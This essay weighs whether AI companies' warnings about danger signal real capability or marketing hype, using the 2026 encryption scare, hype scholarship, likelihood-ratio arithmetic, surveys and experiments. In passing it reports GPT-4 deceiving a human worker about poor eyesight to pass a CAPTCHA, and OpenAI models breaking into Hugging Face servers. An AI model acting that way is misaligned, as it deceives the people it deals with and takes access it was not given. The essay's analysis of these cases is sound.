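# Whether Public Alarm About AI Shows Real Capability or Hype

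## What the question is, and what would count as evidence

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often warn the public that those systems are dangerous, or soon will be. Researchers inside and outside the companies give similar warnings, and newspapers report them. Even before there was an AI industry, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, as ABC News noted in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Turing had no AI product to sell, but many of the people who now give such warnings do. Some readers infer from the makers' fear that the systems must be powerful, while others infer that the warnings help sell them.

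In September 2026, after a new round of warnings from inside the industry, the news site Zeteo published an essay on each side of the question. Nate Soares, an AI researcher and author, argued that the threat is real. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, replied that stories of AI catastrophe generate press and impress investors. People inside the AI companies regard the danger as "a clear reality, not hype", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), while critics see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" from companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development.

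The public is divided too. In a Public First poll of 2,064 American adults for Politico that month, about half thought that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

That poll question was about sincerity, and much of the wider argument is too. But sincerity doesn't settle whether the technology is capable, because someone who believes a warning can be mistaken, and someone who exaggerates for money may be describing a system that works. A warning can also be both sincere and promotional. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, argued this in a discussion that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). She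 said that many researchers and executives may be sincerely worried, and that their warnings still signal to investors that the company's technology is advanced.

### Three claims inside one warning

The word "dangerous" causes part of the confusion. Someone who calls an AI system dangerous may be making a claim about capability, that the system can do some stated thing in tests. They may also be making a claim about significance, that the technology will change the world a great deal once people use it. Usually they are also making a claim about catastrophe, that a particular disaster is likely. A warning can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

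The encryption scare of December 2026 is a good example. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the organisations it advises to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The next day, the magazine Futurism covered the notice under the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026). The headline went well beyond the NSA's wording. It also went beyond the article itself, in which Tangermann wrote that no AI company had announced a way to crack standards such as RSA, a widely used encryption method. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) described for Axios a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

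On 5 December Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, published a joint statement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent.

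The claim about capability holds up well. Two competitors separately made similar finds, and the NSA took them seriously enough to act, although outsiders cannot check the details because the companies did not name the algorithms. The claim about significance has some support, since both companies moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years out to the first half of 2027. The claim about catastrophe that frightened people that week was wrong, because the internet's encryption had not collapsed and was not about to. A slower catastrophe is still possible if somebody else finds the same weaknesses before the rest of the world has switched. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

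AI can also have significant effects without the capability claimed for it, since an employer can replace a writer with a model that writes worse. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) considered the prediction that language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, would soon replace human writers. She judged that the models' proven abilities did not support the prediction, but still thought it entirely possible because of who holds financial power.

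The three claims need different evidence. A test can settle a claim about capability, sometimes within weeks. Outsiders were able to run such tests after Anthropic warned about its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. People can judge a claim about significance only after years of use. Estimates of the chance of human extinction rest on argument and judgment, because there is no record of past cases to count. A critic who finds no good basis for somebody's 10% estimate has therefore said very little about what the system can do, and an impressive test result does not make a forecast of extinction sound.

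### What "hype" means

Sceptics usually call such warnings hype, a word scholars use in at least two ways. Thais applies it to any claim about an AI system's performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. In *Ask Me Anything*, the political scientist Jascha Bareis (2026) defines it as a social dynamic that people create by staging emotions and circulating an "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible" story of growing value. Both definitions involve claims or expectations that go beyond the evidence, and this common element is enough for judging a warning.

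Bareis wanted to explain how ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, became a sensation. He read the websites of six chatbots, public statements by prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from the period up to August 2024. The hype, he concluded, had four building blocks:

- Companies presented programs that predict text as if they were sources of knowledge. OpenAI's landing page carried the invitation "Ask me anything".
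- Users and journalists panicked about uncanny behaviour, such as that of a Microsoft chatbot which tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his wife.
- The press staged the rivalry between technology companies as a battle, more so than the chief executives themselves did.
- Prominent figures spoke of the technology in terms of apocalypse or salvation.

Bareis puts the open letters of 2023 in the last group. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and another compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He sees these letters as part of the hype rather than a reaction against it. They drew attention to a speculative future and away from questions such as who owns the models and data, and no company paused training.

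This is useful evidence about how talk of chatbots spread, but much weaker evidence about the chatbots themselves, because Bareis did not test any. He also picked his speakers for their influence, so he had no quieter warnings for comparison. Drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, he writes that the people who drive hype do not exactly lie, but do not care whether what they say is true. His theory therefore leaves open whether a hyped statement is true, since people who are indifferent to the truth sometimes say true things.

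Hype and real capability can occur together, since it is easier to exaggerate when there is a working demonstration to point to. Bareis holds that hype needs an "innovation trigger" before it gains traction, and ChatGPT had reached 100 million users by February 2023. Thais called the recent advances in AI "undoubtedly impressive" and, in the same sentence, called the hype around them unprecedented.

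Evidence for a claim can also emerge after the claim is made. In 2024 Thais listed general reasoning among the abilities that people attributed to language models without support, and suggested that the models were "perhaps of limited practical utility". Two years later, tests of AI models at two companies had found flaws in the mathematics of working encryption. Thais may well have judged the 2024 evidence correctly, but her judgment that the claims were hype was a poor guide to what AI would be able to do by 2026.

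### How far an alarm should move a reader

If neither the speaker's sincerity nor the label "hype" settles whether a capability is real, readers have to rely on facts they can observe. The three that come up most often are safety concerns voiced by people close to the technology, increased news coverage, and improvements in AI systems' test scores that few people expected.

Each indicator can have another cause. Concern may come from temperament or commercial interest. Attention may come from competition for clicks. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Bareis gave the example of a journalist who reports a very big statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because people will click on it. A surprising test score may come from a flaw in the test. Thais cites a study showing that BERT, an early language model, did well on a test of argument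 because of accidental cues in the data.

The likelihood ratio measures how much an indicator is worth. It is the probability of seeing the indicator if the capability is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the capability is not real. A ratio of 1 means that the indicator carries no information. To use the ratio, a reader states the prior probability (how likely the capability seemed before the alarm) as odds, and multiplies:

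odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a company says its system has some ability, and that 30% of claims of this kind are true. The odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that an alarm accompanies 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The ratio is 1.5, the odds rise to about 0.64, and the probability goes from 30% to 39%. Now take a rarer alarm, which accompanies 30% of the true claims and only 5% of the false ones. The ratio is 6, the odds rise to about 2.57, and the probability goes to 72%. The same sums are easier to follow as counts of 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true:

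| | Common alarm | Rare alarm |
|---|---|---|
| True claims with an alarm | 270 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| False claims with an alarm | 420 of 700 | 35 of 700 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 6 |
| Chance that the claim is true, given an alarm | 270 of 690 (39%) | 90 of 125 (72%) |
| Chance that the claim is true, given no alarm | 30 of 310 (10%) | 210 of 875 (24%) |

The common alarm is weak evidence that an ability is real. Somebody gave a warning in nine out of ten cases where the ability was real, which makes the alarm look excellent in hindsight, but somebody also gave a warning in most of the cases where it was not. The absence of a warning would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability that the ability is real from 30% to 10%.

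The counts in the table would be the same even if everyone who raised the common alarm meant every word. Sincere people can still be wrong, and a researcher who finds nearly every new model frightening gives sincere alarms with a ratio close to 1. A commercial motive doesn't make an alarm worthless. If a company raised the alarm only when it had a system it could demonstrate, its alarms would be informative however much it profited from them. Motive matters only insofar as it changes how often people raise the alarm when it is true and when it is false.

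The same arithmetic helps explain why the dispute lasts. If one reader gives the claim a 5% chance and another gives it 80%, a common alarm with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should move them to about 7% and 86%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they are about as far apart as before.

The indicators are rarely independent. Three indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise the probability from 30% to 59% only if they were independent. In December 2026, the NSA's notice and the headlines were all based on the same disclosures by AI companies, so a reader who treated each as separate evidence would have counted one event several times.

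A reader can use an alarm's base rate instead of the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often similar alarms in the past turned out to concern something real. In the table, it is 39% for the common alarm and 72% for the rare one. This base rate already includes the effect of the alarm, so multiplying it by the likelihood ratio would count that effect twice.

The difficulty is deciding which alarms are similar. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an opinion piece for the campaign Pull the Plug, argues from a long record of failure. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Elon Musk once promised a man on Mars within ten years, and AI companies have warned for years of mass unemployment and loss of control. A bad record is a fair reason for doubt, but none of these cases bears directly on whether an AI system can do what its maker says it can. Gates and Musk were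 making promises rather than raising alarms, and the warnings about jobs and control concern significance and catastrophe. Jones also lists only misses. A useful base rate would also need the hits, taken from a list of alarms compiled without regard to how they turned out.

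## The view that warnings are a form of advertising

Jones calls the warnings he distrusts "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay, but he applied it to critics of technology companies. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase the writer Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). These critics accept a company's claim that its product can do something extraordinary, then warn that the promised benefit is a threat. They dispute whether the product is good for people without questioning whether it works.

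Alarm about Facebook worked in a similar way. After 2016, many people blamed Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, for Brexit and Donald Trump's election. The journalist Joseph Bernstein, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, pointed out that this alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch". Anyone who says that targeted messages swung an election is also telling advertisers that such messages work.

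Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an AI example. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's training and failures, described how GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The card left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then told nearly the same story as a warning. He invented nothing, but the version he passed on made the model look more independent than it was. The missing details weaken the story as evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone, but they don't show what a later model could or couldn't do.

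By the autumn of 2026 writers were also applying Vinsel's word, criti-hype, to insiders. Seymour used it for Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic warning of human extinction, and for Evan Hubinger, who still worked there and put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next decade above 10%. Seymour does not doubt that both men believe what they say. But people who work with the systems every day are not simply repeating a company's press release, so criti-hype in Vinsel's sense does not explain their warnings very well. The case against them also requires the claim that companies gain from being feared.

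### Danger as proof of power

Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. Serazio argues that AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, so investors have to believe the technology is enormously powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. Business customers may also infer that a system able to wipe out civilisation can probably handle routine office work.

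Talk of extinction may benefit AI companies in other ways. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists recruitment as one, because such talk makes the work sound important. An academic with no stake in any company can therefore promote one without meaning to. Bristow and colleagues collected these mechanisms from other people's commentary and reporting, and did not measure any of them.

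Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks "advertising" is too mild a word. Her 2024 essay, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, describes headlines about triumph or doom as the refrain of a dangerous ideology, not "a harmless bit of marketing spin". Her inaugural lecture, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, explains the mistake she thinks this ideology depends on. A language model is a mathematical structure trained on human writing, and it reflects the intelligence in that writing as a mirror reflects a face. AI companies, she says, want people to mistake the reflection for a new mind more capable than their own. On this account, someone who warns of superhuman machines spreads the same false picture as someone who promises them.

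Only some dangers suggest that a product is powerful. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford announcing that its best-selling pickup trucks may burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport wants to show how absurd the AI companies sound, but his example also shows a gap in the argument that warnings are advertising. Nobody would buy a truck because it might catch fire, and no company would boast that its chatbot invents court cases, though that is dangerous too. A warning can work as an advertisement only if the danger comes from the ability being sold, as with a model that can break into computer networks.

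If warnings are mainly advertising, companies should talk freely about the dangers of capable AI and welcome alarm from their staff. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case that fits this prediction badly. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that saw all alarm as free publicity would have had little reason to do that, although it might still want to choose which alarms the public heard.

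The companies' paid advertising doesn't quite fit this view either. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI, and those he describes invite viewers to let it organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. If warnings work as advertising, they probably work on investors and governments rather than households.

Investment surged while the warnings multiplied. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused this. They offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT impressed people and so attracted money, and the rush to build more such systems then made people worry. That is plausible, but they cite no study that looked for an effect of the warnings on investment and found none. Co-author Risto Uuk also works for the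 Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Readers who discount the companies' statements because of the companies' interests should also discount this paper, and then check its reasoning.

If companies would issue the same warnings whether or not their systems were powerful, the warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1 and give readers no reason to think less of the systems. To treat a warning as evidence that a system is weak, a critic would have to show that companies warn more when their products disappoint. Serazio comes close when he writes that the sales pitch has grown "more frenzied" as the economics of AI have become more precarious, but he does not compare the number of warnings with how well the products were doing.

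Two of the best-known sceptics, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, think AI is weak for reasons that have little to do with anyone's motives. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (in print February 2024), they wrote that language models have no understanding of the text they produce, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys. In 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

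The claim that AI is a fortune-telling toy is about capability, so tests can count against it, and they have. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in working encryption while testing new models, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. *"The AI Con" Con*, a blog review of Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, argues that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but has not advanced since. Even if the sceptics are wrong about capability, they can still be right that companies profit from fear.

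Bender and Hanna extend the argument to people with nothing to sell. In their book, they divide AI enthusiasts into "boosters" and "doomers" and argue that the doomers merely add to the hype by exaggerating the industry's importance, according to Eye magazine. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast, they criticized Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on the existential threat of AI. Here criti-hype has its original meaning again. A commercial motive cannot explain why Sanders is worried, so their objection must be that he is wrong about the technology.

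### Who seems fit to control it

Seymour argues that companies keep building something they think might kill everyone because "the risk is the justification". The reasoning is that if conscientious people do not build the technology with proper safeguards, less scrupulous people will build it without them. He notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently acquired. On this view, greater danger makes it more important that the right company wins, so a company that warns of the danger is also promoting itself as that company.

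Critics think such warnings could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules in its own favour. Bristow and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Executives who present themselves as the people who understand the danger can dominate the discussion of how to respond. Expensive safety rules can keep out smaller competitors. A company can also look responsible by calling for regulation of hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the systems it already sells. Vallor raised a broader concern in an interview with The Herald, saying that technology companies constantly tell people that AI "will determine our future". She said the biggest threat is people surrendering their responsibilities to it.

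Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction gave the executives their influence. Executives in many industries have dominated policy discussions because they had money and power, and tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down risks. This comparison does not explain why AI companies emphasize risks instead. They may believe the warnings, or they may do it because danger makes AI look impressive, which it never did for cigarettes.

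California offers a partial test of the claim that talk of catastrophe reliably wins AI companies friendly regulation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies, but he signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings. This outcome is odd if the claim is true, because the new laws dealt with the harms that such talk was supposed to distract from. A critic could reply that having no law on catastrophic risk suited the companies even better. But if both a law and a veto count as regulatory capture, it is hard to see what result would count against the argument.

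The belief that AI is immensely powerful can also lead its maker to lose control of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, argues this in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted letting the US government use the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human supervision. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, then made a deal with OpenAI instead. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because of hype that the doomers had made worse. That is a guess about Hegseth's motives, but officials who believe a technology will decide the future are unlikely to let a company control it.

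### Whether distant dangers crowd out present harms

Hanna and Bender's main complaint is that corporate research on imaginary scenarios draws regulators' attention away from wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and software that helps employers underpay workers. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. They divide it into the claim that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as more investment and more influence for executives, and the further claim that those effects draw attention from present harms.

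Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument that fear of extinction distracts from AI's present harms largely unsupported, because attention is not a fixed quantity. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or rose while fear of extinction spread. Interest in present harms therefore survived, though this evidence doesn't show how much attention they would have received otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

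Other sceptics have questioned the warners' honesty. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* compared talk of AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price thinks attacks on the motives of people who give warnings are mostly noise, unless they bear on how credible the advice is.

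An AI company's motives often do bear on whether its warnings are credible. The Challenger engineers were trying to stop a launch, whereas the companies that warn about AI keep releasing AI systems. Coxon, who resigned, is more like the engineers. Price's principle also concerns how small a risk deserves attention, so it doesn't help establish what an AI system can do.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether frightening stories about AI make people care less about its present harms. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and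 a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi reported no such result for that study.

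| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

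Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their reported significance levels for the 69 hypotheses they tested, because testing that many will produce some effects by chance. Only one result suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. People in the third study also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. The paper's title is a little firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as a lack of consistent evidence for distraction. Hoes can hardly have set out to defend the warnings, since she called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, as *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* noted with irritation.

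These answers came from members of the public who had just read a few headlines. Hanna and Bender worry mostly about regulators, and a legislature's time is limited in a way that a survey respondent's is not. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

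Whether warnings distract people from other problems is a separate question from whether AI is capable, since a real danger can also be a distraction. People who read the frightening headlines did rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This gives some support to the advertising argument's claim that alarm makes a technology look powerful, though the question did not separate what AI "will cause" from what it could cause. Nobody asked the participants whether they would buy the product or invest in the company.

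### What the word "hype" can hide

Some critics on the left accuse the sceptics themselves of causing a distraction. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer agree that there is plenty of hype, and they think it absurd to say that language models have feelings or plot. But they object that calling something hype makes the technical claim that a tool cannot do what its seller promises, and much of the harm from AI does not depend on whether the promise is true.

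Blix and Glimmer's clearest example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to scan social media posts and cancel visas. The software will certainly flag the wrong people. They argue that if the aim is to frighten people into silence, these mistakes help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. They make a similar argument about wages. When a company tells investors that its AI can replace office workers, it also threatens those workers. The threat can hold wages down even if the AI does the job worse, much as cheap furniture took customers from better furniture.

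Blix and Glimmer accept much of what Bender and Hanna say about capability but draw a different conclusion about significance. They give less evidence for the effect on wages than for the visa programme, and mostly predict that effect from what happened in other industries. Their facial recognition example is harder to answer. Showing that the software misidentifies people, and Black people more often than white people, exposes an exaggerated claim, but they think software that never made a mistake would still do harm in the hands of a racist police force, and might do more.

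## The view that warnings come from people who can see the capability

When accused of advertising, people at AI companies often reply that they are describing what they have seen. A company trains and tests a model before anyone outside can use it, so its staff know things about the newest systems that the public does not, which economists call private information. If the staff grow more frightened when they see a stronger system, their fear is evidence about that system, even for readers who cannot examine it.

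In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a combination of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. One model was newly released. OpenAI was still testing another internally and called it "even more capable", ABC News reported. Outsiders learned what that model had done only because OpenAI disclosed it.

The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is about as well placed as anyone to know how close the companies are.

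Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the warnings of September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. His post appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If he is right, the public hears a milder warning than colleagues do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were advertising. A month later, describing his old job to the New York City Council, he said that AI now writes most of the code and that people no longer check it as carefully (华尔街见闻, *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, 2026).

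An insider can observe how colleagues check code. But Coxon also told the council that humans were more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, which he cannot observe in an unreleased model. His access makes him a good witness on capability, but his prediction of catastrophe is at best a better-informed guess. Closeness may even be a reason for doubt. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of earlier technologies suggest the people nearest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed.

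### Worried people with nothing to sell

Fear of AI is older than the AI industry. Less than a decade after Turing's 1951 prediction, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would not be able to stop them. AI companies therefore did not invent the fear to sell products. Neither man had a capable machine to observe, which shows that people can come to fear AI through argument alone. An insider's fear therefore does not have to come from anything the insider has seen.

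Today's academics do have systems to look at, and many of them started out cautious. The "AI winters", when AI research had a bad name for promising too much, left university researchers wary of predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who remembers that caution at a meeting in 2017, reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers feel sure AI won't manage soon. The observation is useful because it describes a change of mind among people who were in the habit of being cautious. However, it draws partly on an event that an AI safety nonprofit organised, and the guests at such an event are not a random sample of researchers.

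Government evaluators come closest to having an insider's access without owning shares in the company. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests some models before their release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, also has no product to sell. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident that had prompted many of that month's concerns. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the panel concluded that people's success in stopping the incident did not guarantee that they could keep control of more capable systems.

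A warning from China is even harder to explain as American salesmanship. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Two months earlier, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China was calling the American companies' appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic". The party has no reason to help those companies raise money. But it may have other reasons to publish a frightening story, such as justifying tighter control of China's own AI firms, and the essay may have relied on the American companies' disclosures for its evidence of danger.

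Even a survey of outsiders can have ties to campaigners on the issue. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reported that a majority of the US national security professionals surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

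### "Fake" or "dangerous"

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. He wrote that external critics tend to think AI "is fake and sucks", while people who build or study it tend to think it is "real and dangerous". He sided with the second camp, noting that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the next year. He took the spending as "a signal that they have already seen something real", which applies the private-information argument to investment instead of warnings.

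Newton accused the first camp of focusing on AI's failures while practitioners extended what it could do at its best. His main example was Gary Marcus, who had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered incorrectly. GPT-4 later answered them correctly. Marcus replied that developers often train new models on the published examples, so a model can pass those and still make the same kind of mistake elsewhere. That was a fair caution about his prompts, but it cannot explain the weaknesses that tests in late 2026 found in working encryption, since nobody had published those for a model to learn.

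Other writers objected to the sorting itself. Stiefel argued in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk* that many sceptics think AI is both flawed and dangerous, because an unreliable system does more damage when the public trusts it. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called the contrast a false dichotomy and said that sceptics tend to document risks. The subtitle of Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* began "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured." Benjamin Riley, in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, proposed at least nine groups of sceptics. One group is technical sceptics, who study what the systems can do and enjoy finding where they fail. The programmer Willison (2024) thought that description of himself was about right.

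Newton's two camps leave out people like Willison, who examine the technology closely without having decided beforehand that it is a fraud or a menace. These people are especially useful to a reader trying to judge an alarm. If nearly everyone inside the field were alarmed, as Newton's contrast suggests, a reader would learn very little from one more alarmed insider.

### What researchers answer when somebody asks them

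Surveys reach well beyond company staff and the people who choose to speak in public. In March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues published the newest large survey to ask about extreme risks and make its full method public. Its results look very different from those of the earlier, better-known survey by the research group AI Impacts, which explains its methods in its *FAQ*.

| | O’Donovan and colleagues | AI Impacts |
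|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | June–July 2024 | 2023 |
| Authors of AI papers invited | 99,516 | About 20,000 |
| Responses in the final sample | 4,260 | 2,778 |
| Response rate, by its own count | 7.6% | 15% |
| Question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | The probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" |
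| Answer | 3% named existential risk | Median 5% |

AI Impacts puts the response rate of the rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at 4%. About 7.6% of the people invited started the questionnaire, but only about 4% gave answers that the researchers kept. Either rate is low enough that the people who didn't reply could have changed the result.

The two surveys' answers are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is more likely and already happening. In the 2024 survey, the most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). More researchers named hype (5%) than existential risk, although another 4% named the problem of aligning and controlling AI. The 2023 survey shows that some researchers take extinction seriously, but few put it first in the 2024 survey.

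Researchers answered both surveys well before the systems of 2026 existed, so their answers were not reactions to those systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. People can hold that policy opinion for several reasons.

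A forecasting panel from May and June 2026 is more helpful, because it tied the danger to capability. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The panel's superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate predictions, gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. AI experts gave 62% and the general public 35%.

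### Who becomes an insider

Most people who join an AI company believe the technology will matter a great deal before they see any confidential information, so an insider's alarm partly reflects who applied for the job. It is stronger evidence when the insider's view has changed. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that after a decade in AI the speed of progress still surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

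This kind of selection can happen without a commercial motive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees of a Harvard event on the subject a question similar to the AI Impacts one. Before the event began, their median answer was about 50%. Only 4% of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) worked for frontier companies, but almost all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, which few people would do if they thought the danger was imaginary.

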